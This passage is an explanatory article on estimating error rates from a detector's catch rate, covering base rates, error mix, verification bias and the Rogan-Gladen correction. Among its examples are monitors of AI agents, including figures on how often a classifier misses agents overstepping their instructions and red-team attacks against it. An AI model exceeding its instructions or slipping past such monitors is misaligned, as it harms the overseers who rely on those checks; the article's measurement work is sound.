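# Extrapolating an error detector's measured catch rate to new inputs

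## What is a catch rate, and what is it used to claim?

Developers of language models increasingly use one automated system to check the output of another. For example, a language model grades a second model's answers, a code critic looks for bugs in a proposed patch, or a monitor inspects the commands that an AI agent is about to run. A *detector* is any such system that marks each output as containing an error or not. A detector can read everything a model produces, whereas human grading is slow and expensive. But detectors miss some errors and flag some outputs that have none, so developers test them on examples whose errors they already know. A detector's *catch rate* is the share of those known errors that it flags, also called recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate.

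Catch rates often serve as headline numbers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier that screens commands in the company's coding agent blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, while paid testers who saw the same commands stopped 13.6%. Most readers of such a figure want to know how often things go wrong in ordinary use. Estimating that from a catch rate takes several more quantities and some assumptions that are easy to overlook.

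### The basic quantities in one example

Suppose a company wants to know how often its assistant answers customers wrongly. It has a detector and a *calibration set*, a collection of labelled examples used to measure the detector. People checked all 5,500 answers in the set by hand and found errors in 500. The detector flags 450 of those 500, so its catch rate (c) is 90%. It also flags 50 of the 5,000 correct answers, so its *false alarm rate* (f), the share of error-free outputs it flags, is 1%. Medical papers usually report its complement, specificity, which is 99% here.

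The company then runs the detector on 100,000 unchecked answers. The questions behind those answers are the *target inputs*, the inputs about which the company wants to make a claim. The detector flags 2,000 answers, a *flag rate* (p) of 2%. The company wants to know the *error rate* (θ), the share of answers that contain an error. The flag rate is a poor estimate of it because some flags are false and the detector misses some errors. If the catch rate and the false alarm rate both carry over from the calibration set, a correction formula given later shows that 2,000 flags imply about 1,124 errors. The detector would catch 90% of those errors, about 1,011, and falsely flag 1% of the other 98,876 answers, about 989, for a total of 2,000 flags.

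| | Contains an error | Error-free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,011 | 989 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 113 | 97,887 | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,124 | 98,876 | 100,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that truly contain an error. Here it is 1,011 out of 2,000, or about 51%.

These rates describe a detector at one setting. The classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has two stages, a quick filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With both stages running, misses rose to 17% and false alarms fell to 0.4%. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models that check bibliographies for invented references, and found that rephrasing the prompt moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37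 percentage points.

Even the term "flag" may need a definition. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the built-in judge of an assistant that takes food and drink orders. The judge attached a note about a suspected bug to 125 of 220 conversations, but the pass/fail gate that could block a release failed none of them, because its developers had never connected it to the judge's quality scores. The system's flag rate is 57% if flags are the judge's notes and zero if they are the gate's failures.

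Papers also define sensitivity, or the true positive rate, in two opposite ways. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define it as the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer. Their specificity is therefore the catch rate, and their sensitivity is one minus the false alarm rate. The judge in their example wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, so its catch rate is 70% and its sensitivity is 90%. A reader who mistook that sensitivity for the catch rate would overstate the share of errors caught by 20 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) follows the same convention, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) defines the true positive rate for failures, so it equals the catch rate. Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false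 alarm rate, is the same under both conventions.

### What "catches 90% of errors" leaves open

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are right, depends on how common errors are, so the catch rate alone doesn't determine it. In the calibration set above, both were 90%, since 450 of the 500 flags fell on real errors. But the company built that set with one wrong answer for every ten right ones. The 100,000 unchecked answers contain about 88 right ones for every wrong one, so false alarms make up more of the flags, and precision drops to 51% even though the detector works as it did before.

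Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, traces the mistake to confusion of the inverse. For example, dogs are likely to have four legs, but an animal with four legs is not therefore likely to be a dog. The catch rate is the proportion of errors that are flagged, while precision is the proportion of flags that are correct, and only precision depends directly on how common errors are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict an agent's misconduct before it happens, uses the older name, the base-rate fallacy, and therefore reports precision at an assumed rate of 8% bad cases.

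Published detectors show the size of the effect. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue, a language-model judge had a catch rate of 95.4% and a false alarm rate of 5.6%. With 8.1% of cases truly rogue, about 60% of its alerts were correct. Kim and colleagues tested checkers for invented references. Over half of the entries in their main test sets are fake, but they take 2% as a realistic share for papers submitted to a conference. At 2%, one in every six to ten references flagged by the best of the independent checkers they tested would be invented.

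Nor does a 90% catch rate mean that 10% of outputs are wrong. The 10% is a share of the errors, which in the example comes to 113 missed errors among 100,000 answers. On its own, a catch rate carries no information about the error rate, since a detector can catch nine errors in ten from a model that errs constantly or from one that hardly ever does. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) sets out the exact link for the answers that escape review. In the notation used here,

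error rate among unflagged outputs = θ(1 − c) / (1 − p),

or about 0.12% for the company's 98,000 unflagged answers. Were errors ten times as common, the same detector would leave about 1.3% of the unflagged answers wrong. A gain in catch rate is therefore worth much more on an error-prone population than on a clean one.

Developers of language-model judges most often report agreement with human raters, which is an even weaker guide. A detector that never flagged anything would agree with the truth on 98.9% of the company's answers and catch no errors. Zhang and colleagues went beyond agreement by having people read their ordering assistant's transcripts in full. In one batch, the release gate had caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that the reviewers confirmed, and in another it had caught none of 23 defects. With only nine problems, the 95% interval is wide, from 6% to 55%, but even its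 upper end is far below what a high agreement score would suggest.

### The catch rate is an average over error types

Errors differ in how easy they are to spot, so a single catch rate conceals a spread. If a calibration set holds several types of error, then

c = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

where each cₖ is the catch rate for one type and each wₖ is that type's share of all the errors in the set. These shares are the *error mix*.

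Suppose the company's 500 known errors are 450 wrong figures and 50 missing warnings. The detector flags 432 of the wrong figures (96%) and 18 of the missing warnings (36%), so it catches 450 of the 500 errors, or 90%. If there were 250 errors of each type instead, the same detector would flag 240 wrong figures and 90 missing warnings, and its catch rate would be 66%. At that rate, the same 2,000 flags among the unchecked answers would correspond to about 1,538 errors instead of 1,124, and the number missed would rise from 113 to 523.

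Gaps of this kind are common in practice. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares ways to have language models review generated work. The strongest reviewer from a different model family caught 58% of factual errors and 53% of inconsistencies, but no reviewer caught more than 31% of errors that depend on the operational context. Most of the models that Kim and colleagues tested caught nearly every reference with an easy defect such as placeholder authors, and did worst on swapped author lists and on titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. Their benchmark sensibly includes roughly equal numbers of each type of defect so that the types can be compared, but the overall detection rate therefore reflects a mix the builders chose, which need not resemble the mix in any real bibliography.

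Anthropic's figures for its command classifier show how much a catch rate can depend on the weight given to each kind of case. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 real actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of a system. Pooling the two sets would give a catch rate of about 94%, almost entirely because synthetic cases outnumber real ones by nearly twenty to one, since real ones are hard to collect. Anthropic reported the two sets separately and called the 17% miss rate "the honest number".

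The false alarm rate is also an average, taken over different kinds of error-free output. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) holds the share of attacks at 2% and varies only the harmless cases. One detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all belonged to a harder class. The weighting can matter too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) concerns the share of a platform's views that go to forbidden content, so the catch rate and the false alarm rate must both be averaged over views. If widely seen items are also harder to judge, a validation set that counts every item once will misstate both rates.

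### Three claims of rising strength

With its measurements in hand, the company could make any of these statements:

- The detector flags 90% of errors like those in the calibration set.
- About 1.1% of the assistant's answers to questions like those in the calibration set are wrong.
- About 1.1% of the assistant's answers to a different group of customers, with different questions, are wrong.

The statement about the detector needs the fewest assumptions. The hand labels must be right, the 500 errors must be a fair sample of the kind of error in question, and the detector must stay at the setting the company tested. Sampling error is modest with 500 errors, giving a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 92%. Defining an error can be harder. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of their checkers depended on whether a real paper cited with wrong details counts as a hallucination, and conferences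 have not agreed on whether it does. The statement may hold even for errors that someone planted on purpose, as long as it is limited to planted errors of that sort.

Estimating an error rate for the same kind of question also requires a false alarm rate and a flag count from a fair sample of the assistant's answers. When errors are rare, the estimate is more sensitive to the false alarm rate than to the catch rate. If the false alarm rate were 2% instead of 1%, false alarms alone would produce all 2,000 flags, and the data would fit an assistant that makes no errors. The estimate also assumes that both average rates hold for the answers the assistant gives. For the catch rate, this means that the assistant's errors come in roughly the same mix as the calibration set's, or that the detector catches all types about equally well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes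 a similar extrapolation. It used a language model to decide whether points from different reviews of a paper were similar, then corrected the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs using rates measured on 164 labelled pairs. It lists the assumption that those rates are constant across the full set as a limitation.

One can check the result if people have labelled a random sample of the same population. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) built a detector for wrong reference answers in benchmarks that test the translation of questions into database queries. They used it to estimate that about 37% of the answers were wrong in the development set of BIRD, one such benchmark. They also examined 200 randomly chosen queries by hand and found 34% wrong, a difference within the sampling error for 200 queries. The company in the example has no such sample. Errors make up 9% of its calibration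 set only because the company chose to include that many.

Moving to different inputs adds an assumption that the calibration set cannot test. If the company repeats its 1.1% estimate, it assumes that the assistant errs as often on the new questions as on the old ones. It could instead run the detector on the new answers and correct the new flag count with the old rates. This is better because it allows the error rate to change, but it still assumes that the detector catches errors and wrongly flags correct answers at the same rates as before. Trevethan cautions against treating such rates as fixed attributes of a test, and a judge's rates can change when only the model it grades changes. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two smaller models' answers to the same set of biology questions. Youden's J was 0.38 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09, hardly better than chance, on those of Gemma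 3 12B.

The safety firm Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases. After the developers strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published the figure with a warning that it does not measure the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

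## How is a catch rate measured when nobody knows all the errors?

The denominator of a catch rate is the number of true errors, including those the detector missed, which are hard to count. Precision is easier to measure because a developer only has to check some of the flags. Pradel and Sen (2018), in *DeepBugs*, trained programs to find certain bugs in JavaScript code and ran them on 50,000 files. They inspected 150 of the warnings and confirmed 102 as real problems, a precision of 68%. This doesn't measure how many bugs the programs missed in the same files. Measuring a catch rate requires errors known from a source other than the detector, and the choice of source determines what the calibration set can estimate.

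| Source of the known errors | What the set can estimate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in real outputs | Catch rate on the planted types | Error rate, error mix, catch rate on natural errors |
| Simulated population | Every rate, inside the simulation | Every rate for real outputs |
| Reports and bug trackers | Catch rate on errors that someone noticed | Error rate, catch rate on unnoticed errors |
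| Pooled findings of several detectors | Which detector finds more, a minimum count of errors | Catch rate on errors that all the detectors miss |
| Fully labelled random sample | Every rate, for the population sampled | Precise catch rates, if errors are rare |

### Planted errors and simulated populations

Planting errors is the easiest way to measure a catch rate. Pradel and Sen wrote a program that swaps the arguments of function calls in existing code, which probably turns correct code into a bug. They did this to get training examples, since searching bug trackers for thousands or millions of bugs of one kind would be extremely difficult. A tester who plants errors can make as many as needed, so sampling error nearly disappears. But the tester decides which types to plant, in what proportions and how conspicuous to make them, and the number planted doesn't show how often natural errors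 occur. The tester also only presumes that the untouched outputs are correct, so if the detector flags a natural bug among them, the tester will count it as a false alarm.

In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) study datasets that software compiles by extracting numbers from scientific papers. To test checks based on physical laws, they took published measurements of two crystals and corrupted one number at a time, for example by dropping a decimal point or a minus sign. The checks, which use equations that link the measurements, caught eight of the ten corruptions. They missed a 10% error and a swapped value that hardly affected the equations.

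The same researchers also built a simulated population, a synthetic "literature" in which they knew the truth about every value. It contained about 1,300 reports on 400 invented materials, and 15% of the reports were wrong. Their detector combined limits on plausible values, an exact equation, comparison between papers and a model that predicts each material's value from similar materials. It caught 81% of the errors, and 85% of its flags were correct, which implies a false alarm rate of about 2.5%. The catch rate varied widely by type of error:

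| Type of error | Share of the errors | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or scale | 18% | 100% |
| Wrong value copied from paper to paper | 16% | 78% |
| Misread digit or decimal point | 14% | 57% |
| Value of a different quantity | 14% | 96–98% |
| Value of another, often similar, material | 14% | 55% |
| Lost measurement condition | 12% | 96–98% |
| Invented value | 12% | 68% |

The detector did worst on errors that produce plausible numbers. If better software eliminated the unit errors and left the other types in the same proportions, the overall catch rate would fall to about 75%, with no change in the detector.

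A simulation allows comparisons that real data can't support. Manoj and colleagues, for example, used one to show that comparing papers catches no errors when a material has only one or two reports, and 86% of them when it has more than ten. The overall catch rate of 81% is less useful, because they chose the error mix and the noise to resemble their own project but did not estimate either from it. They warn against reading the percentages as predictions for a real database. They also note that their invented materials are easier to predict than real ones, which favours the model-based part of the detector.

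### Errors that people reported or detectors found

Bug trackers contain natural errors. Amann, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors*, used them to test four programs that look for incorrect use of software libraries, such as code that fetches the next item from a list without checking that there is one. The researchers had collected 90 misuses by reviewing more than 1,200 reports in existing bug datasets and surveying developers. Such a collection includes only errors that someone noticed and recorded, so it can't show how many went unreported. Errors that crash a program are likely to be over-represented, while those that quietly give a wrong result may never appear.

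Amann and colleagues therefore added errors that the detectors themselves had found. They ran all four detectors on five software projects, and two reviewers examined up to 20 of the top-ranked findings from each detector on each project. The reviewers confirmed 17 of the 230 findings, or 14 distinct misuses after removing duplicates. None of the 14 was in the bug-report collection. Pooling findings this way takes little time, because reviewers look only at what a detector has flagged.

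The researchers then measured each detector against both groups of errors. The best of the four, called DMMC, caught 2 of the 39 misuses from bug reports (5%) and 9 of the 14 pooled misuses (64%). But DMMC itself had contributed eight of those nine to the pool. It caught one of the six that only other detectors had contributed. The other three detectors caught none of the 39 misuses from bug reports.

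The gap exists partly because the two sets contain different types of error. All 14 pooled misuses were missing checks before the code reads from a collection, whereas the bug reports also included missing method calls, missing exception handling and several other types. More fundamentally, an error that every detector misses can never enter the pool, so a detector's share of the pool overstates its catch rate. The pool also leaves out errors that detectors find but rank too low for the reviewers to see. DMMC ranked its two catches from the bug reports 309th and 613th among its findings, and the reviewers read only the top 20.

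A measured catch rate depends on the test conditions as well as the source of the errors. These detectors learn correct usage from examples, so Amann and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which they supplied 50 copies of the correct code for each misuse. With those copies, a detector called GrouMiner caught 31 of 64 known misuses (25 of the 64 were hand-written examples). Without them, it caught none of the 53 misuses in real projects.

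### What a random sample costs

If people label every output in a random sample, nobody has to choose which errors to include. The sample gives the catch rate, false alarm rate, error rate and error mix for the population it came from. The amount of labeling needed depends mainly on how common errors are. Zhou and colleagues checked 200 random database queries by hand and found 68 with wrong reference answers, enough for a useful estimate of a catch rate.

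At an error rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about 10 errors, though any number from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. If the detector catches 9 of 10, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from roughly 56% to 99.7%. Reviewers would have to label about 50,000 random outputs to collect 500 errors, the number in the company's calibration set. The sample of 1,000 gives a much more precise estimate of the false alarm rate, because 990 of the outputs are correct. If the detector flags 10 of those, the interval for its false alarm rate is about 0.5% to 1.9%.

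Complete labelling helps less if the sample isn't random. Manoj and colleagues compared all 112 values that their software had accepted from three papers with a hand-checked reference. They found 30 defective values, and a set of simple checks caught 21 of them, or 70%. With 30 errors, the 95% interval is about 51% to 85%. They used these papers because a reference already existed. They describe the audit as a stress test, since the papers were dense with tables and one was a scan. An earlier screening had also removed some of the more obvious errors, so the 70% applies to errors that survive it.

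### Verification bias

Reviewers who label outputs at random spend most of their effort on correct ones, so they are tempted to check everything the detector flagged and only a few of the rest. If they then calculate the catch rate from the checked outputs alone, it will be too high. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Doctors send most patients with a positive test for a biopsy or other conclusive examination, but few of those with a negative test, so most of the cases that the test missed are never found.

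The company from the earlier example can easily make this mistake. Its detector flagged 2,000 of 100,000 answers. Reviewers check all 2,000 and find 1,011 errors. They also check a random 980 of the 98,000 unflagged answers and find one error. The detector flagged 1,011 of the 1,012 errors they found, so its catch rate appears to be 99.9%. The apparent false alarm rate is even further off. The detector flagged 989 of the 1,968 correct answers they checked, or 50%, although its true false alarm rate is 1%.

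The remedy is to allow for how thoroughly the reviewers checked each group. Suppose they check a share π₁ of the flagged outputs and a share π₀ of the unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group. If the flagged group contains T errors and the unflagged group M, the reviewers will on average find π₁T and π₀M of them. Dividing each count by its share recovers T and M. So if they actually find x₁ errors among the flagged outputs and x₀ among the unflagged,

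estimated catch rate = (x₁ / π₁) / (x₁ / π₁ + x₀ / π₀).

Here π₁ is 1 and π₀ is 980 / 98,000, or 0.01. The one missed error the reviewers found therefore represents about 100, and the estimate is 1,011 / (1,011 + 100), or 91%, close to the true 90%. The same weights correct the false alarm rate to 1%. If the reviewers had checked equal shares of both groups, the weights would have cancelled and the simple calculation would have been right.

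Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, apply this weighting to algorithms that search hospital records for patients with a given condition. Survey statisticians know it as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Begg and Greenes had arrived at an equivalent correction in 1983 by way of Bayes' theorem. In the notation used here, with p for the flag rate,

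c = P(error | flag) · p / [P(error | flag) · p + P(error | no flag) · (1 − p)].

The company's reviewers found errors in 50.55% of flagged answers and in 1 of 980 unflagged ones. With p at 2%, the formula again gives 91%.

The bias can be large in real data. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses records of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 went on to the invasive examination that settles whether they have coronary artery disease. Among those 471, the scan had caught 195 of 200 cases, or 97.5%. But about 30% of the patients with a positive scan had the invasive examination, compared with only 3.5% of those with a negative one. Applying the Begg–Greenes formula to these counts lowers the catch rate to about 82%. The mistake used to be common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies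 from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias.

Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty, because the estimate depends on a few missed errors. If the company's reviewers had found two errors among the 980 unflagged answers instead of one, the estimate would have been 83% instead of 91%. With one error, the 95% interval is about 65% to 99.7%, even though the reviewers labelled 2,980 answers. They had already checked every flag, so they could not narrow the interval by checking more of them.

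About a third of random samples of this size would contain no missed errors, and the formula would then give a catch rate of 100%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because its sample contained no missed cases. Finding one missed case would have reduced it to 70%. Tang and colleagues calculate the largest number of missed errors that could plausibly exist when a sample contains none. For the company that number is about 366, so it could claim only that the catch rate is at least 73%.

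The estimate also tends to be too high on average, because finding too few missed errors raises it by more than finding too many lowers it. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which the true catch rate is 25% and the estimates average 31%. The bias is worst when targets are rare, samples are small and the true catch rate is low.

The correction assumes that, within the flagged and unflagged groups, reviewers are equally likely to check errors and correct outputs. A random draw guarantees this, but other ways of choosing may not. Suppose the company had instead checked unflagged answers that customers complained about. If that made wrong answers twice as likely to be checked as the 1% average, the one error would stand for about 50 missed errors instead of 100, and the estimated catch rate would be 95%. If wrong answers were half as likely to be checked,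 the estimate would be 83%. This ratio is usually unknown, so one method Arifin and Yusof describe is to try a range of values and report the resulting range of catch rates.

Pooled findings have the same bias, because reviewers check only what at least one detector flagged. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension of the Begg–Greenes method to several screening tests. To apply it to pooled findings, reviewers would also need to label a random sample of the outputs that no detector flagged.

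### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the reviewers' verdicts as the truth, an assumption that Tang and colleagues make explicitly. Suppose instead that reviewers recognise a share s of true errors and wrongly label a share a of correct outputs as errors. If their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, a fully labelled random sample will on average give

measured catch rate = [θsc + (1 − θ)af] / [θs + (1 − θ)a],

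where θ is the error rate and c and f are the true catch rate and false alarm rate.

Reviewers can distort the measured catch rate far more by labelling correct outputs as errors than by overlooking errors. Suppose the error rate is 1%, the catch rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 1%. If reviewers overlook a fifth of the errors at random, the measured catch rate stays at 90%, and the measured false alarm rate rises only to about 1.2%. But if they label 1% of correct outputs as errors, the measured catch rate drops to 46%, because about half of the labelled errors are correct outputs that the detector was right not to flag. Weighting makes this worse, since a single correct answer labelled as an error in the company's sample of 980 unflagged answers would count as 100 missed errors.

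Reviewers often miss the same errors as the detector, because subtle errors are hard for both. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 errors, and reviewers recognise all 90 but only five of the other ten. The measured catch rate is then 90 out of 95, or about 95%. Reviewers who know which outputs the detector flagged may also examine those more closely. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Reviewers can guard against this by judging every output the same way, without seeing the flags.

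A detector's own rules can also influence which values are labeled as errors. In the audit by Manoj and colleagues, the checks caught 21 of the 30 values labeled defective, or 70%. Comparison with the reference showed that 17 of the 30 were wrong. The other 13 broke rules of form or symmetry, or contradicted their own source text, which were exactly the faults the checks looked for. The checks therefore caught all 13, but only 8 of the other 17, or 47%. The catch rate also depends on how an error is defined. If every value that failed to match the reference had counted as an error, the checks would have caught 24 of 48, or 50%.

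Having two people label each output shows where they disagree. Amann and colleagues measured their reviewers' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.94 for deciding whether a finding was a real misuse and 0.83 for deciding whether it identified a particular known misuse. The reviewers had 18 disagreements in the second task and resolved eight of them in the detectors' favour. They credited the detectors with 74 catches in that task, so a stricter reading could have lowered the catch rates noticeably.

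High agreement doesn't show that the labelling rule is right. In all 17 findings that the reviewers confirmed for the pool, the code lacked a check, but the detector had reported only a missing method call. The reviewers had agreed to accept such findings as useful hints. A rule requiring the detector to identify the missing check itself would have left the pool empty.

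## How does a flag rate become an error rate, and how precise is the result?

The flag rate is the sum of the errors that the detector catches, a share cθ of all outputs, and its false alarms, a share f(1 − θ):

p = cθ + f(1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = f + (c − f)θ, and solving for θ gives the correction formula,

θ = (p − f) / (c − f).

The numerator is the part of the flag rate that false alarms alone would not produce. The denominator is Youden's J, the amount by which the flag rate rises as the error rate goes from zero to 100%. For the company with the customer-service assistant, p is 2%, f is 1% and c is 90%, so θ is 0.01 / 0.89, or about 1.12%, which gives the earlier figure of 1,124 errors in 100,000 answers.

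Rogan and Gladen derived the formula for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Epidemiologists still use the formula, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges.

### When the raw flag rate is too high or too low

The flag rate overstates the error rate when false alarms outnumber missed errors, and understates it when missed errors outnumber false alarms. The two balance when the error rate equals

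f / (f + 1 − c).

For the company's detector, the flag rate equals the error rate when 0.01 / 0.11, or 9.1%, of the answers are wrong. The original calibration set of 5,500 answers has exactly this error rate. Its 50 false alarms cancel its 50 missed errors, so counting flags would look accurate on that set alone. Among the unchecked answers, where errors are much rarer, the flag rate is nearly twice the error rate. If 30% of the answers were wrong, the detector would flag 27.7%, slightly too few.

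*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looks for security vulnerabilities in "skills", add-on packages that extend what an AI agent can do. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of them. In a hand-checked set of 200, the classifier caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 harmless ones, so its balance point is about 25%. Because the flag rate is close to that point, the correction only moves the estimate from 26.1% to 26.5%. The corrected estimate is still imprecise, because with so few checked skills, sampling error in the catch rate and false-flag rate alone adds about 5 percentage points of uncertainty on either side.

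A detector with a low catch rate can severely understate the error rate. Zhang and colleagues consider a release gate like their ordering assistant's, which caught about a fifth of the recurring problems. They calculate that if such a gate reported a defect in 10% of cases, the true share would be between 29% and 56%. The range covers catch rates of 18% to 22% and false alarm rates of zero to 5%, which are assumed because they had not measured the false alarm rate. They offer the result only as an order of magnitude, partly because they measured the catch rate on recurring problems, whereas the formula needs one measured on the same units as the flags, here single turns of a conversation. When the gate reported no defects, the formula could only give an estimate of zero or less, whatever the catch rate.

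Sometimes a developer can settle part of the question without the detector. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents keep within the limits of an assignment when they are under pressure to reach a goal. Mechanical checks establish some violations with certainty, and a language-model judge, which flags too much, reviews the runs where they don't. If the checks find violations in a share m of all runs and the judge flags a share q of the rest, the corrected estimate is

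m + (1 − m)(q − f) / (c − f).

Here c and f must describe the judge's performance on the runs that the mechanical checks did not settle, which may be harder than average. The benchmark's main results are the mechanical share, which is a lower bound, and the uncorrected combination. The corrected figure is a sensitivity analysis because the judge's rates come from a pilot audit.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

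The formula's three inputs are all estimates. If n is the number of target outputs, m₀ the number of correct calibration examples and m₁ the number of erroneous ones, the variance of the estimated error rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² c(1 − c)/m₁] / (c − f)².

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, credit this formula to Rogan and Gladen as well. Each term in the brackets is the sampling variance of one input multiplied by the square of its weight, which is how strongly that input affects the estimate. The flag rate has weight 1. The false alarm rate has weight 1 − θ because false alarms can occur only on correct outputs, and the catch rate has weight θ because only errors can be caught or missed. Dividing by the square of Youden's J converts the total from the flag-rate scale to the error-rate scale.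 The square root of the result is the standard error, and 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate give an approximate 95% interval.

Suppose the company had labelled a smaller calibration set of 1,000 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the detector had flagged 10 of the correct answers and 90 of the wrong ones. The rates and the estimate of 1.12% would be the same as before.

| Input | Measured value | Standard error of the input | Resulting standard error in θ | Share of the variance |
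|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 2% of 100,000 | 0.04 points | 0.05 points | 2% |
| False alarm rate | 1% of 1,000 | 0.31 points | 0.35 points | 97% |
| Catch rate | 90% of 100 | 3.0 points | 0.04 points | 1% |

The estimate of 1.12% has a standard error of 0.36 points, so its 95% interval is plus or minus about 0.7 points, or roughly 430 to 1,820 errors among the 100,000 answers. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, so running the detector on another million answers would hardly narrow the interval. With the original set of 5,000 correct and 500 wrong answers, the interval would be plus or minus 0.3 points.

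When the validation study is small, a single false positive can greatly change the corrected estimate. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate of prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. It would have been 5.7% with no false positives among the 32, and negative with two.

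The same weakness undermined a prominent study early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting for demographic differences between the sample and the county, they estimated an infection rate of 2.5% to 4.2%, which implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the official count. But the test had given 2 false positives among 401 samples known to be negative, which is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 1.8%. A rate of 1.5% would be enough to explain every positive. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) carries this uncertainty through the calculation and, without the demographic adjustment, obtains a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the infection rate. It concludes that the data gave no strong evidence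 of a substantial infection rate.

Because the catch rate has so little weight, its sampling error barely widens the interval. The company measured its catch rate with a standard error ten times that of its false alarm rate, yet labelling 10,000 wrong answers instead of 100 would narrow the interval only from plus or minus 0.70 points to 0.69. But the estimate can still be far off if the catch rate is different for the unchecked answers. If the detector catches only 45% of the errors there, because they are of a kind it handles badly, the same 2% flag rate would mean an error rate of 2.3%, twice the estimate and well above the top of the interval. Any true catch rate below about 56% would put the error rate outside the interval. When errors are rare, the interval is almost the same whether or not the catch rate is right, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the catch rate is right.

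### When Youden's J is close to zero

Dividing by Youden's J magnifies any mistake in the flag rate or the false alarm rate. A difference of one point between p and f corresponds to 1.1 points of error rate at the company's J of 0.89, and to 11 points at a J of 0.09. When J is zero, the detector flags wrong and correct answers equally often, so its flag rate doesn't depend on the error rate.

The highest J in Fiedler's maths and biology tests was 0.67. J for Mistral Large's grading of Gemma's answers was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Edwards and colleagues point out that the formula still works for a detector that flags correct outputs more often than wrong ones, provided the developer knows that it does. But when the interval includes zero, the developer doesn't know whether more flags mean more errors or fewer. Fiedler advises trusting every estimate less when J is low,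 since switching to another correction method often won't solve the problem.

Correction also makes the flag rate less precise. It removes most of the bias but adds the noise in c and f. Lee and colleagues calculate how many labels it takes before correction reduces the bias, for a judge with equal miss and false alarm rates and an equal number of correct and wrong examples. The total is roughly (1 + J) / J², which is 3 labels at a J of 0.8 but 110 at a J of 0.1. Reducing the noise takes many more labels. They also used GPT-4.1 to rank six chatbots by how often people preferred their replies. With a tenth of the labelled data set aside for calibration, the raw verdicts reproduced the human ranking in 86% of trials, and the corrected ones in only 46%. With four-tenths set aside, the raw ranking was right in 61% of trials and the corrected one in 75%. For two other judges, whose raw rankings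 were almost never right, correction helped even with the small calibration set.

The formula returns an impossible error rate when the flag rate isn't between f and c. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* has a typical rule for this. Its judge's false alarm rate was 3.2%, so the analysis set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the judge called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. Impossible estimates can arise by chance alone. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) got them in 4% of about a million simulated datasets, even though the simulated test behaved exactly as it had in calibration. Outside a simulation, an impossible estimate can also be a sign that the measured rates don't apply to the population, and replacing it with zero hides that sign. Flor, Weiß and colleagues suggest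 that it may then be better not to correct at all until the problem is resolved.

### Dividing labels between correct and wrong examples

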